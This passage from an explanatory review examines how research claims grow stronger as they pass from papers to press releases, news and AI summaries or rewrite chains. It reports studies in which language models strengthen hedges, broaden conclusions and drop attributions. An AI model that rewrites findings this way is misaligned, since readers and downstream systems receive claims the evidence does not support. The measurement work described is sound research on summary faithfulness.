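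The abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so the rates amount to about one hedge per three abstracts before ChatGPT and one per four after it. Even before ChatGPT, most abstracts in this field had no hedge from the list.

Jang and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with AI writing tools removing expressions of caution. They argue that if research norms had changed instead, assertive words would have become more common as hedges became rarer. But they did not know which papers were written with AI, and they split the papers at a single date although people adopted these tools gradually. The data also begin only in 2020, so it is hard to tell whether hedging was already declining.

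The size of the fall also makes it harder to believe that AI is the only cause. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that AI had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share held for the whole period after ChatGPT's release, AI could explain a 23% fall only by removing practically every hedge from the abstracts it modified. The true share may well be higher at machine-learning conferences and in 2025, so AI could still be the main cause.

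Hedging was also declining elsewhere long before ChatGPT. Yao, Wei and Wang (2023), in *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, counted hedges in the full texts of research articles that the journal *Science* published from 1997 to 2021, and found a significant decrease. A *Science* news report, reproduced in part in Behind the Black's *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*, a blog post, gives the figures: 115.8 hedges per 10,000 words in 1997 and 67.4 in 2021, a fall of 42%. (These rates are not comparable with those in *SciZoom*, because Yao and colleagues searched for about 50 terms and read whole articles.)

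Yao and colleagues suggest that authors drop hedges to promote their research. Their evidence is that hedging fell as the language of scientific papers grew more positive. This is weak support, since any two trends that run steadily over the same 25 years will correlate.

Older papers also seem to weaken the argument from assertive words. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, compared 240 articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020 in four disciplines, and checked by hand that each word they counted worked as a hedge or a booster. Between 1960 and 2020, hedges fell by 38% in mechanical engineering and 40% in physics, while boosters fell by only about 7% in each. Jang and colleagues attribute nearly the same pattern to AI, but here it appeared without any chatbots. However, Yang and Guo also describe earlier research in which hedging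 generally rose in biology and electrical engineering between 1965 and 2015. The decline in hedging at machine-learning conferences may therefore have several causes, plausibly including AI writing.

These counts compare different papers rather than two versions of one claim, so they don't measure claim strengthening directly. Machine-learning researchers may now have better evidence and need fewer hedges.

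### From paper to press release and news

The most thorough comparison of papers, press releases and news is Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They gathered all 462 press releases about health-related studies that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. Coders spent three to four hours on each set and looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

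- advice to change behavior that was more direct or explicit than the advice in the paper;
- causal claims that were stronger than the paper's, where the study had found only a correlation;
- conclusions about people that went beyond the paper's, where the study had used animals, cells or simulations.

The coders rated causal claims on a scale that could work equally well for checking AI summaries. For papers that reported a relationship, the scale rises from "wine is associated with cancer" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "wine increases cancer risk". The coders rated the headline and first two sentences of each press release and news story, where writers nearly always put the main claim, and compared them with the strongest statement in the paper's abstract or discussion.

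| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News with it, if the release had it | News with it, if the release did not | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6 to 51) |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 (15 to 211) |

Each rate covers only the releases to which it could apply. The rate for causal claims, for example, covers the 182 releases about correlational studies. An odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages. When the release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of stories did too, which gives odds of 81 to 19, or about 4.3. When it did not, the odds were 18 to 82, or about 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of roughly 20. Stories were about four and a half times as likely to exaggerate when the release did (81% against 18%),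 not 20 times as likely. The intervals are wide, especially for conclusions about people, which rest on 115 stories.

The coders did not judge whether the stronger wording was scientifically justified. Some papers are probably too cautious, and a press release could be right to go further, though Sumner and colleagues found that releases rarely explained why. They think their rates of exaggeration are more likely to be too low than too high, because many papers already overstate their results, and a press release that repeated an exaggerated abstract would have counted as accurate. They cite an earlier study of spin in trial reports, in which only four of 41 news stories contained spin that the abstract lacked.

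They also found no clear evidence that exaggeration made news coverage more likely. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Exaggerated press releases probably cause exaggerated news, but the study was observational and can't prove it. The researchers recorded what press offices had written and did not decide which releases would exaggerate. Some papers may be easy for anyone to exaggerate. If a study finds a correlation between wine and cancer, for example, a press officer and a journalist could each write that wine causes cancer, even if the journalist never saw the release. Other research shows that journalists rely heavily on press releases, so this explanation is less likely, but still possible. The figures on coverage have the same problem, because press officers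 may exaggerate most when a study is dull.

These results seem to conflict with Pei and Jurgens's finding that news described findings with slightly less certainty than abstracts did. But certainty is separate from causal force and scope, and a journalist can write that a drug "could" help patients when the study was on mice. Pei and Jurgens also used a different starting point, the abstract. If abstracts are often stronger than discussions, news could sound less certain than the abstract and still be no more cautious than the paper as a whole. They also took their news findings from sentences containing words such as "find" or "conclude", so they would have missed many headlines.

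The Behind the Black post that gives the figures for *Science* contains two errors of the kind to look for at this step. Its opening sentence describes scientists making "claims of absolute certainty without hesitation or even proof", but Yao and colleagues only counted hedges in one journal. They did not assess proof, and an article with 67 hedges per 10,000 words still expresses some hesitation. The post also says that *Science* published their analysis, but they analyzed articles from *Science* and published the results in *Scientometrics*. A reader who compared the post only with the news report it quotes would catch the overstatement, but might need the paper to notice the wrong journal.

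### A randomized trial of press release wording

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested whether press releases influence the news by changing some of them at random. Nine UK press offices sent in 312 health-related releases before publishing them, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups.

For one group of press releases, the researchers suggested wording for the headline and main claims that matched the type of study, with "may" or "is associated with" for correlations and direct causal statements for experiments. For another, they suggested adding an explicit statement about cause, such as that an observational study cannot show that wine caused the cancer. A third group received both kinds of suggestion, and the control group only an irrelevant one, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could accept,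 edit or reject any suggestion. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group the releases belonged to.

The researchers analyzed the results in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as originally assigned, whether or not a press office took the suggestions. It preserves the randomization, so it can support conclusions about cause. An as-treated analysis compares releases by their final wording. This better reflects the text journalists read, but it is observational, because press offices decided which releases used careful wording.

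| Outcome | As assigned: with suggestions / without | As published: careful wording / without |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that match the type of study | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claims in news that match the type of study | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| News with a statement about whether the study can show cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

In the randomized comparison, only the result for headlines is statistically significant, and the effect is small. It came entirely from the group given both kinds of suggestion, where 62% of headlines matched. In the group given only suggestions about the claims, 49% matched, slightly fewer than the 52% in the control group. The trial was too small to test such combinations properly, so this pattern could be due to chance.

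The randomized comparison had little chance of detecting an effect on news because press offices were already writing more carefully. Among releases about observational studies, 82% of main claims were suitably cautious in the groups without suggestions, compared with 91% in the groups with them, so the resulting news could hardly differ much. The as-treated differences are large and fit the earlier findings, but they add little to Sumner and colleagues' evidence about cause.

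Adams and colleagues detected no loss of news coverage from careful claims. In the randomized comparison, 55% of releases led to news, both with and without the suggestions. But the wording hardly differed between the groups, so this comparison was too insensitive to detect a benefit and could also have missed a loss of coverage. The wording differed more in the as-treated comparison, and coverage was again almost the same, at 58% and 60%.

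News coverage was 53% when explicit statements about cause were suggested and 56% when they were not, a difference that could be due to chance. When releases were grouped by their published wording, coverage was higher for those that contained such a statement (66%) than for those that did not (52%). Caveats may make a release more credible, or press officers may add them to studies they expect to be popular. On this evidence, careful wording seems unlikely to reduce coverage much, though a small reduction remains possible.

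Adams and colleagues also word their claim differently across sections of the paper. In the abstract, they write that caveats "may penetrate into news", but in the conclusions they write that caveats "can penetrate through to news and even to news headlines". The first AI summary in the deception probe example contained the same change from "may" to "can". Here the abstract is more cautious than the conclusions, so a reader shouldn't assume that the conclusion is always safer to quote.

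When a press release contained an explicit statement about cause, only 20% of the resulting stories had one too. When the release's main claim was suitably worded, 67% of stories also used suitable wording, compared with 39% when it was not. Caution seems more likely to survive when it is part of the main claim than when it is in a separate sentence that the next writer can leave out.

Press offices can evidently change their habits. Explicit caveats appeared in fewer than 10% of releases about observational studies in 2014 and 2015, but in more than 30% of the drafts press offices submitted for the trial. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* links an earlier improvement to the publication of Sumner and colleagues' study, but notes that natural fluctuation or other changes at the time could explain it.

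### What carries over to AI pipelines

A rough calculation from Sumner and colleagues' figures suggests that 70% to 85% of the exaggerated news stories, depending on the kind of exaggeration, followed a press release that already contained it. Someone who checked those stories only against the releases would have missed the exaggeration in most of them. It would be the same mistake to check a pipeline by comparing each summary only with its input, and never comparing the final version with the results in the original paper.

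The early steps deserve the most attention. If the first AI system in a pipeline writes "detects" where the researchers wrote "may help", the final report will be wrong even if every later system copies the summary accurately. Correcting the first summary takes one edit, but once other documents repeat the error, someone has to find and correct each of them.

The exaggeration rates for press releases and news should not be assumed to hold for AI systems. Sumner and colleagues blame exaggeration mainly on competition between universities, their growing habit of self-promotion, and the pressure on journalists to produce more in less time. Scientists usually approve the press releases about their own work, and in a preliminary survey a surprising number called theirs exaggerated. An AI system that summarizes a paper for an internal report has no university to promote, though its training may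 reward confident wording for other reasons. There is also no reason to expect such a system to match the journalists, who exaggerated in only 10% to 18% of stories when the press release had not. How AI models rewrite findings, including as news, needs to be measured separately.

The desire for publicity can still affect a pipeline's summaries through the documents it reads. An AI system that searches the web for a new result may well find the press release and news coverage before the paper, and all three come from people who wanted the result to be noticed. The operator can instruct the system to use press releases and news stories only to find the paper, and to take the claim from the paper's results and discussion. If the system can access only the abstract, it should note this next to the claim in its summary.

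## Measuring the change in one AI summary or rewrite

Marking claims by hand on the five dimensions is practical for the few claims that a decision depends on. To measure how often a model strengthens claims, researchers have to compare hundreds of summaries with their sources, often with software. Their methods detect different changes, so two studies of the same model can report very different rates and both be right.

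### Four ways to measure it

The easiest method is to count the hedges in the source and in the summary. But a claim can become stronger without losing a hedge. Belem and colleagues give an example in which researchers wrote that they "show" a single meal had a lasting effect, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's paraphrase was that the analysis "proves" it. Neither sentence contains a hedge, so the count is zero for both. The count can also fall without any claim becoming stronger, because a summary may leave out a hedged claim.

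Another method is to have software score the certainty of each text separately, then subtract one score from the other. Pei and Jurgens and Wührl and colleagues trained models to do this. To test such models, Belem and colleagues had larger models change a few words in each of 400 scientific findings, making one version that sounded less certain and another that sounded more certain. They retrained Wührl and colleagues' model and used it to score the texts from −1 to 1. The weakened versions scored a median of 1.03 points below the originals, but the strengthened versions scored only 0.04 points above them.

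The likely reason is that published findings already sound confident, so their scores start near the top of the scale. One of Pei and Jurgens's models gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Software like this picks up a loss of confidence but tends to miss an increase, so it is poorly suited to detecting claim strengthening. Pei and Jurgens used such software to find that news sounds less certain than abstracts, so this limitation may partly explain their result.

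Showing a model both texts and asking which one sounds more certain works better. In a trial of this method, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini identified the direction of the change in 99 of 100 weakened pairs and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. It did less well on 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. It called the new version stronger in nine and weaker in four, and in another 25 its answer depended on which text came first. If a study reports that a model changed the certainty of 10% or 15% of texts, much of that could be noise from the judging model.

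Direct comparison can also miss the loss of a number. In one of Belem and colleagues' examples, the original text reports that bleeding led 4.7% of trial patients on one treatment to stop taking it, compared with 1.7% on another. The rewrite says only that "significantly more" patients stopped, yet the judge rated the two texts as almost equally certain.

None of these methods can catch an abstract that is already exaggerated, because that requires comparing its claims with the paper's own evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes this comparison. It first searches the body of a paper for the passages, figures and tables that bear on a claim from the abstract or introduction. It then scores the claim from 0 (the evidence fully supports the wording) to 1 (clearly overstated). The team developed the system on 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning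 papers. Eight language models scored the claims, once from the paper alone and again with each peer review of the paper. Adding a review raised the score by only 0.028 on average.

The team also rewrote one claim at several strengths and scored each version against the same evidence. The claim was about how embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, move during training. A version saying that observations "suggest" the movement is one of several factors scored 0.1. One describing a "consistent" movement that "clarifies" neglected regions scored 0.6, and one beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85. This is an easy test because the paper contained no proof, so the last version was false.

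For less obvious cases, the scores are rough. The best version of the system that James and colleagues trained themselves missed the reference scores by 0.15 on average, so it can't reliably tell a 0.1 from a 0.2. The reference scores came from language models, and when two people with PhD-level knowledge checked 30 of them, agreement between the people and the models was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely. They tested the system on what researchers wrote about their own work, so anyone who wants to use it on AI summaries should first check it on a sample of them.

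### Broader conclusions in AI summaries

The best-known study of AI summaries, Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), measured scope rather than certainty. It used 4,900 summaries from ten models, of which 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 600 summarized full medical articles.

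They counted a text as "generalized" if at least one of its conclusions took any of these forms:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a statement in the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people studied;
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a treatment.

A text counted as "restricted" if all its conclusions were quantified, in the past tense and purely descriptive. For example, one abstract reported that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

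Because these criteria are mostly grammatical, people can apply them consistently. A third coder, who did not know which texts were summaries, independently marked 100 texts, and Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement beyond chance of 0.79 to 0.95. But the criteria ignore hedges. In one of their examples, an abstract reports that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 writes that the results "suggest" coffee "does not" increase them. This counts as an overgeneralization, even though the summary adds the hedge "suggest".

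The table gives results for the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalized conclusion. Each model received a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalized summaries, plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
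| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

People usually quote the study as finding that the worst models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. That range is the net increase on medical abstracts for three of the ten models, ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek, calculated by subtracting the 20 generalized abstracts from each model's count. DeepSeek with the plain request gives 46 − 20 = 26, and Llama 3.3 with the accuracy request gives 93 − 20 = 73. The same calculation gives between −1 and 20 for the Claude models.

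The method probably misses a lot of broadening outside medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a generalized conclusion, so a summary of one of those could not count as an overgeneralization, however much it broadened the claim. GPT-4 Turbo's net increase with the plain request was 33 summaries across all 200 abstracts, 30 of them from the medical half.

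Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), and of the models in the table only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant then think of one. Another possibility is that the accuracy request led models to write longer summaries. These would have had more chances to include a generalized conclusion, one is enough to count, and the analysis does not adjust for length. Under either explanation, asking a model to be accurate can't be relied on to preserve a claim's scope.

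Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts write for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles, but the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (3.06 to 7.70). The study's abstract calls this "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the result because 4.85 is an odds ratio. The comparison left out the Claude models, which had generalized least. Press officers might well have generalized more than the experts did.

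### Whether a broader summary is a mistake

Some of these broader conclusions may be appropriate. People outside science want to know what a result means for them, and "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is more useful to them than a past-tense sentence about the participants in a trial. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics can make research easier to understand and that science depends on generalizing from samples. They used the source text as the standard and did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions. They defend this by arguing that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for the conclusions to be extended.

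That is a good defense in a pipeline, where the reader is often another AI system that will never receive the original restriction. It is weaker for lay summaries, which have to be worded to suit their audience. But the follow-up survey by Peters and colleagues found that laypeople read generics more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers do, which suggests that generics are a risky way to simplify.

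The survey also suggests that generics do little to make findings more convincing. On a five-point scale, participants rated past-tense conclusions 0.05 points more credible than generics, and hedged conclusions 0.14 points less credible than generics. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized treatment effect, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Another 16% chose the past tense, and only 6% chose the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment".

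ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, one of which included the explanation that hedging can "dilute the message". It also rated generic conclusions about one point more credible than laypeople did, while DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.69 points more credible. But DeepSeek-V3.1, like the people surveyed, usually preferred "This study suggests" (56%). The survey recorded stated preferences and did not test which wording left readers with the most accurate beliefs. If a pipeline has to produce lay summaries, it seems safest to write them in a separate final step, so that no other AI system works from the broader version.

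### How to calculate certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues provide the most careful measurement of certainty. They start from *c*, the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the change in one rewrite as:

certainty difference = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

A positive difference means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. Two further figures describe a whole set of rewrites:

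certainty distortion = (stronger rewrites + weaker rewrites) ÷ all rewrites

inflation-to-deflation ratio = stronger rewrites ÷ weaker rewrites

Suppose a model rewrites 100 findings, and 30 come out stronger, 15 weaker and 55 unchanged. Certainty distortion is (30 + 15) ÷ 100 = 45%, and the ratio of strengthened to weakened findings is 30 ÷ 15 = 2. Both figures are necessary. A model that strengthened 10 findings and weakened 5 would also have a ratio of 2 but would distort only 15% of findings. One that strengthened 23 and weakened 22 would distort 45% with almost no overall bias, but anyone relying on one of the 23 would still be reading a claim stronger than the original.

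A hundred rewrites is a small sample for estimating the ratio of stronger to weaker rewrites. With 30 stronger and 15 weaker, the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 55% for distortion, but about 1.1 to 3.7 for the ratio. Comparing two models on their ratios would require several hundred rewrites from each.

Because separate scores are so unreliable, Belem and colleagues have gpt-5.4-mini estimate the difference by comparing the two texts, without ever calculating *c* itself. The texts are labeled only "Text A" and "Text B", so the labels don't reveal which is the original. The model gives its reasoning, then one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. They convert the answers to a scale from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain).

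Language models often favor a text because of its position, so the judge sees each pair twice, once in each order. If the two answers agree in direction but differ in strength, the weaker answer counts. If they disagree in direction, the pair counts as unchanged. In the scientific tasks, the two orders gave conflicting answers for 7% to 18% of pairs, depending on the task and the model that wrote the text. When Belem and colleagues gave the conflicting pairs to a stronger model, GPT-5.1, it rated half of them as ties and could not settle another third.

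The judge was checked against 129 human annotators, all with at least an undergraduate degree. Each annotator compared 20 pairs from a set of 240, so each pair received about 11 opinions. The annotators' agreement beyond chance was only about 0.25. One reader's opinion that a rewrite sounds more certain is therefore weak evidence, and even a judge that matched one reader perfectly would often differ from another.

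Belem and colleagues therefore compared the judge with the annotators' average. The judge's rank correlation with that average was 0.47, while a typical annotator's with the average of the others was 0.34. So the judge is a reasonable substitute for one annotator, and possibly better, but it will still be wrong about many individual pairs. It is more useful for comparing rates across hundreds of rewrites than for deciding whether one summary is faithful. All 240 pairs came from scientific findings, so there is no equivalent check for the medical results below.

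### How often models change a finding's certainty

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings, first as a paraphrase and then as a sentence for *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients. The prompts were short, like those an ordinary user would write, and did not mention certainty.

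| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray reports, paraphrased | X-ray reports, simplified | Ratio, findings | Ratio, X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
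| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The percentages measure certainty distortion, and each ratio covers both tasks of its kind. Most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, usually 1.5 to 2 times as often. The exceptions were gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3. On scientific findings, both strengthened and weakened claims about equally often. On X-ray reports, gpt-5.4-nano strengthened claims three times as often as it weakened them, while Llama 3.3 mostly weakened them.

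Scope and certainty need separate measurements, as Llama 3.3 shows. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, it broadened conclusions more than any other model but did not tend to make findings sound more certain. A test for certainty alone would have missed the broadening.

The distortion rates include very small changes. When Belem and colleagues counted only the news rewrites that the judge called "clearly" more or less certain, the rate fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. Four of the five models still strengthened claims 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they weakened them. For a pipeline that rewrites each claim once, the lower range is probably the better guide to how often a reader would notice a change. The older scoring software gave 29–42% for the same news rewrites. A distortion rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the threshold.

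The models' bias toward certainty does not seem to result from the mix of findings tested. A very tentative sentence has little room to become weaker, so a sample full of hedges would make any model look biased. To rule this out, Belem and colleagues ranked the findings by certainty and compared equal numbers from the top and the bottom. Apart from gpt-5.4-nano, the models strengthened 50% to 75% of the most tentative findings and weakened 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about a fifth of the most confident findings.

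Shortening explains part of the strengthening, because hedges take up words. But when Belem and colleagues looked only at news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still strengthened about half of them. Many of the changes involved verbs. For example, one paper says that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed this to "Scientists have discovered", while gpt-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence".

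Belem and colleagues also ran the judge on sentences that journalists had written about the same findings, and it detected a change in 23.9% of them. The rates for AI models were two to three times as high, but the comparison is unfair for two reasons. The journalists were writing whole articles, with other information available and editors to satisfy, and nobody had asked them to rewrite a single sentence. The sample also favors the journalists because it includes only findings whose news version people had already rated as a close match, which probably removed some of the worst distortions. A fair test would give journalists and models the same findings and the same instructions.

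Larger models did not reliably distort less. On news rewriting, distortion was 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 56% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, and 75% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 70% for the larger Gemini 3.5 Flash. But it was 44% for gpt-5.4-nano and 46% for the full GPT-5.4. On X-ray paraphrases, size made no consistent difference.

The direction of the changes varied even more. In news rewriting, Gemini 3.5 Flash strengthened 50% of findings and weakened 20%, while GPT-5.4 strengthened 15% and weakened 31%. But when GPT-5.4 paraphrased X-ray reports, it strengthened 16% and weakened only 3%. A model's record on one kind of text is therefore a poor predictor of how it will change another.

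The two studies also report opposite effects of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important summaries. Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more certainty distortion at 0 than at their usual setting of 1, mostly because more rewrites strengthened the claim. The studies used mostly different models and measured different things, so they may both be right. A low temperature might preserve a claim's scope but weaken its hedges, so an operator should test the setting before relying on it.

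The results for whole abstracts are the most relevant to a research pipeline. Belem and colleagues had the same five models paraphrase 500 abstracts from 2020 and summarize each in one sentence. The judge matched the claims that appeared in both texts and compared the certainty of each pair. The models distorted 15% to 25% of claims, a lower rate than for single sentences, but the distortions leaned much more toward strengthening. Claude Haiku 4.5 strengthened claims 11.3 times as often as it weakened them, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 10.8 times. Gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3, which had been balanced on single findings, strengthened claims 3.1 and 3.6 times as often as they weakened them.

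These figures are less certain than the sentence results because nobody has checked the claim-matching judge for academic abstracts against human opinion. The judge also compares only the claims that both texts contain, so the rates may understate how much caution a summary loses. For example, if an abstract warns that the sample was small and the summary omits that warning, the rates don't change.

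Newer models have replaced all of those tested here, and results varied too much between models and tasks to predict how the newer ones behave. Anyone running a pipeline can repeat the measurement on the pipeline's summaries, showing the judge each pair in both orders. Adding some pairs that a person has written to be equally certain shows how often the judge reports a change where there is none. If it does so for 13% of them, as in the trial, a distortion rate of 15% in the pipeline is hardly evidence of a problem, but a rate of 45% is. The operator should repeat the test after changing the model or prompt.

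## Measuring the change over a chain of AI systems

A pipeline usually rewrites a claim more than once. Small changes could add up, or later steps could undo them. Researchers can't tell which happens by measuring single rewrites, so they have to run the whole chain.

### How a transmission chain works

In a transmission chain, each participant receives only the previous participant's text and passes on a new version, as in the children's game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the design in 1932 to study how people remember and retell things. Every participant gets the same task, so any steady drift in one direction comes from the repetition rather than from a change of instructions.

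Chains of people are the natural comparison for chains of AI systems, but there is little evidence on what happens to hedges when people pass a claim along. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, write that expressed uncertainty diminishes as people repeat things, but the two studies they cite are about a different effect, in which people rate a statement as truer after seeing it repeatedly. Belem and colleagues list chains of human rewriters as future work.

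Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield published a study of chains of language models in 2023. Two larger studies followed, neither of which measured certainty. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains starting from 20 human-written texts. They asked models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and tracked its toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) studied how facts and meaning drift in chains of translations.

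Perez and colleagues did supply a useful way to describe where a chain is heading. They fit a straight line to the results:

value at the end = *a* + *b* × value at the start

If *b* is 1 and *a* is 0, each text keeps its initial value through the chain, and if *b* is 0, all texts end at the same value regardless of where they started. They use the term "attractor" for the value that texts move toward, and found that attraction was stronger when the instructions gave the model more freedom. Asking a model to write a briefing may therefore move a text further than asking it to paraphrase.

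### Five rewrites of the same sentence

Belem and colleagues extended their test from single rewrites to chains. Each of their five models paraphrased a sentence, then its own paraphrase, and so on for five steps. The judging model compared every version with the original sentence, so it could detect small changes that added up over several steps.

For scientific findings, most of the change came at the first step, when the shares of stronger and weaker versions both jumped before leveling off. For sentences from chest X-ray reports, the share of stronger versions kept rising through the fifth step, while the share of weaker ones stayed nearly flat, below 15% for every model except Llama 3.3. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the X-ray sentences after one step and 40% after five. Across models, this increase ranged from 13 to 20 percentage points.

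The judge's false alarms could explain part of the 20%, but they are less likely to explain the doubling, because they would affect every step at the same rate.

In one chain, the report first said there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). Later versions said they "may be present", and then that they "are present". In another chain, an opacity was first said to be something that "could represent" early pneumonia. Later versions described infiltrates "suggested by" the opacity, and finally infiltration "evidenced by" it. A reader who saw only two neighboring versions might accept each change as a fair paraphrase.

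The X-ray sentences may have drifted further because they had more hedges to lose. They contained 4.84 hedges per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings, partly because Belem and colleagues chose half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertain wording. As they acknowledge, the two sets also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that hedges caused the greater drift.

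The changes in the X-ray chains also tended to go one way. Once a version sounded more certain than the original, later versions rarely went back. Versions that sounded less certain were less stable, and more versions crossed from weaker to stronger than from stronger to weaker. An operator therefore can't count on a later step to correct an earlier one.

The leveling-off in the scientific chains is a little misleading too, because it only describes how many findings changed. The judge also scored how much they changed, and those scores moved toward greater certainty between the first and fifth steps in every task. Some findings that were already stronger than the source probably became even stronger.

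Software that compares the overall meaning of two texts is a common safeguard, but it would have missed these changes. It gave the rewrites high similarity scores throughout because the scores depend mainly on whether the texts share a subject, and "are present" and "may be present" refer to the same effusions.

### A hundred steps from one news article

Ghafouri and Ferrara ran much longer chains of 100 steps, with 100 runs for each starting text, all on Gemini 3.0 Flash. At every step, they told the model to share the important parts of the information with the next AI agent. Unlike a request to paraphrase, this instruction invites the model to leave things out.

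Their first study used an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. They marked 26 items, such as names, dates, quotations and percentages, and checked which ones remained. On average, 8.8 were left after 100 steps, and most of the loss happened in the first 20. The text shrank to about 50 words. The city's name was kept in every run and about a third of the dates were kept, but quotations and percentages usually disappeared within three steps. Hedges had a half-life of one step, meaning half were gone after a single rewrite. A final instruction to write for a human reader restored almost nothing.

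Ghafouri and Ferrara infer "certainty inflation" because the hedges disappear while the assertions they qualified often remain. Their data offer little support for this inference. They tracked only two hedges, both in one article. One was a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase". The other, that the mayor "acknowledged concerns", is barely a hedge because it reports something the mayor said.

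Ghafouri and Ferrara also tracked three claims, such as the councilman's objection that the timeline was unrealistic, and these had a half-life of one step as well. A summary that drops a claim along with its hedge omits the claim without strengthening it. Showing that claims were strengthened would require counting how many of the versions that kept a claim had lost its hedge, and Ghafouri and Ferrara do not report that count.

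The only final text published from this study is still hedged. It contains the phrase "potential budget overruns of up to 40%", and "potential" is arguably more cautious than "likely". A search for the original phrase would count the hedge as lost, even though another hedge replaced it.

The printed text does strengthen claims in other ways. The article attributes the worry about the timeline to a councilman who voted against the plan, while the final version states "a high probability of schedule delays" without attribution. The 40% was the overrun on a 2019 park renovation, but the final version uses it as the upper limit for the libraries. The final version also dates the start of work to January 2024, though the article gives no year. On the five dimensions used earlier to mark claims, the clearest damage is to attribution and to conditions and numbers. Counting hedges would not reveal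 either kind of damage.

Attribution also weakened in another of their studies. The starting text described three views of how organizations should handle personal data, each introduced as a perspective that some people hold. After 100 steps, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of the three views, and only 59% still acknowledged that every option has drawbacks. The count relies on keywords and may understate how much survived, because the printed final text still touches on all three concerns. But it presents them as three "primary trade-offs" of data management, without attributing them to anyone. If the same thing happened to a dispute between research groups, a reader would learn which topics were involved but not who disagreed or why.

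### Hedged and assertive texts meet in the middle

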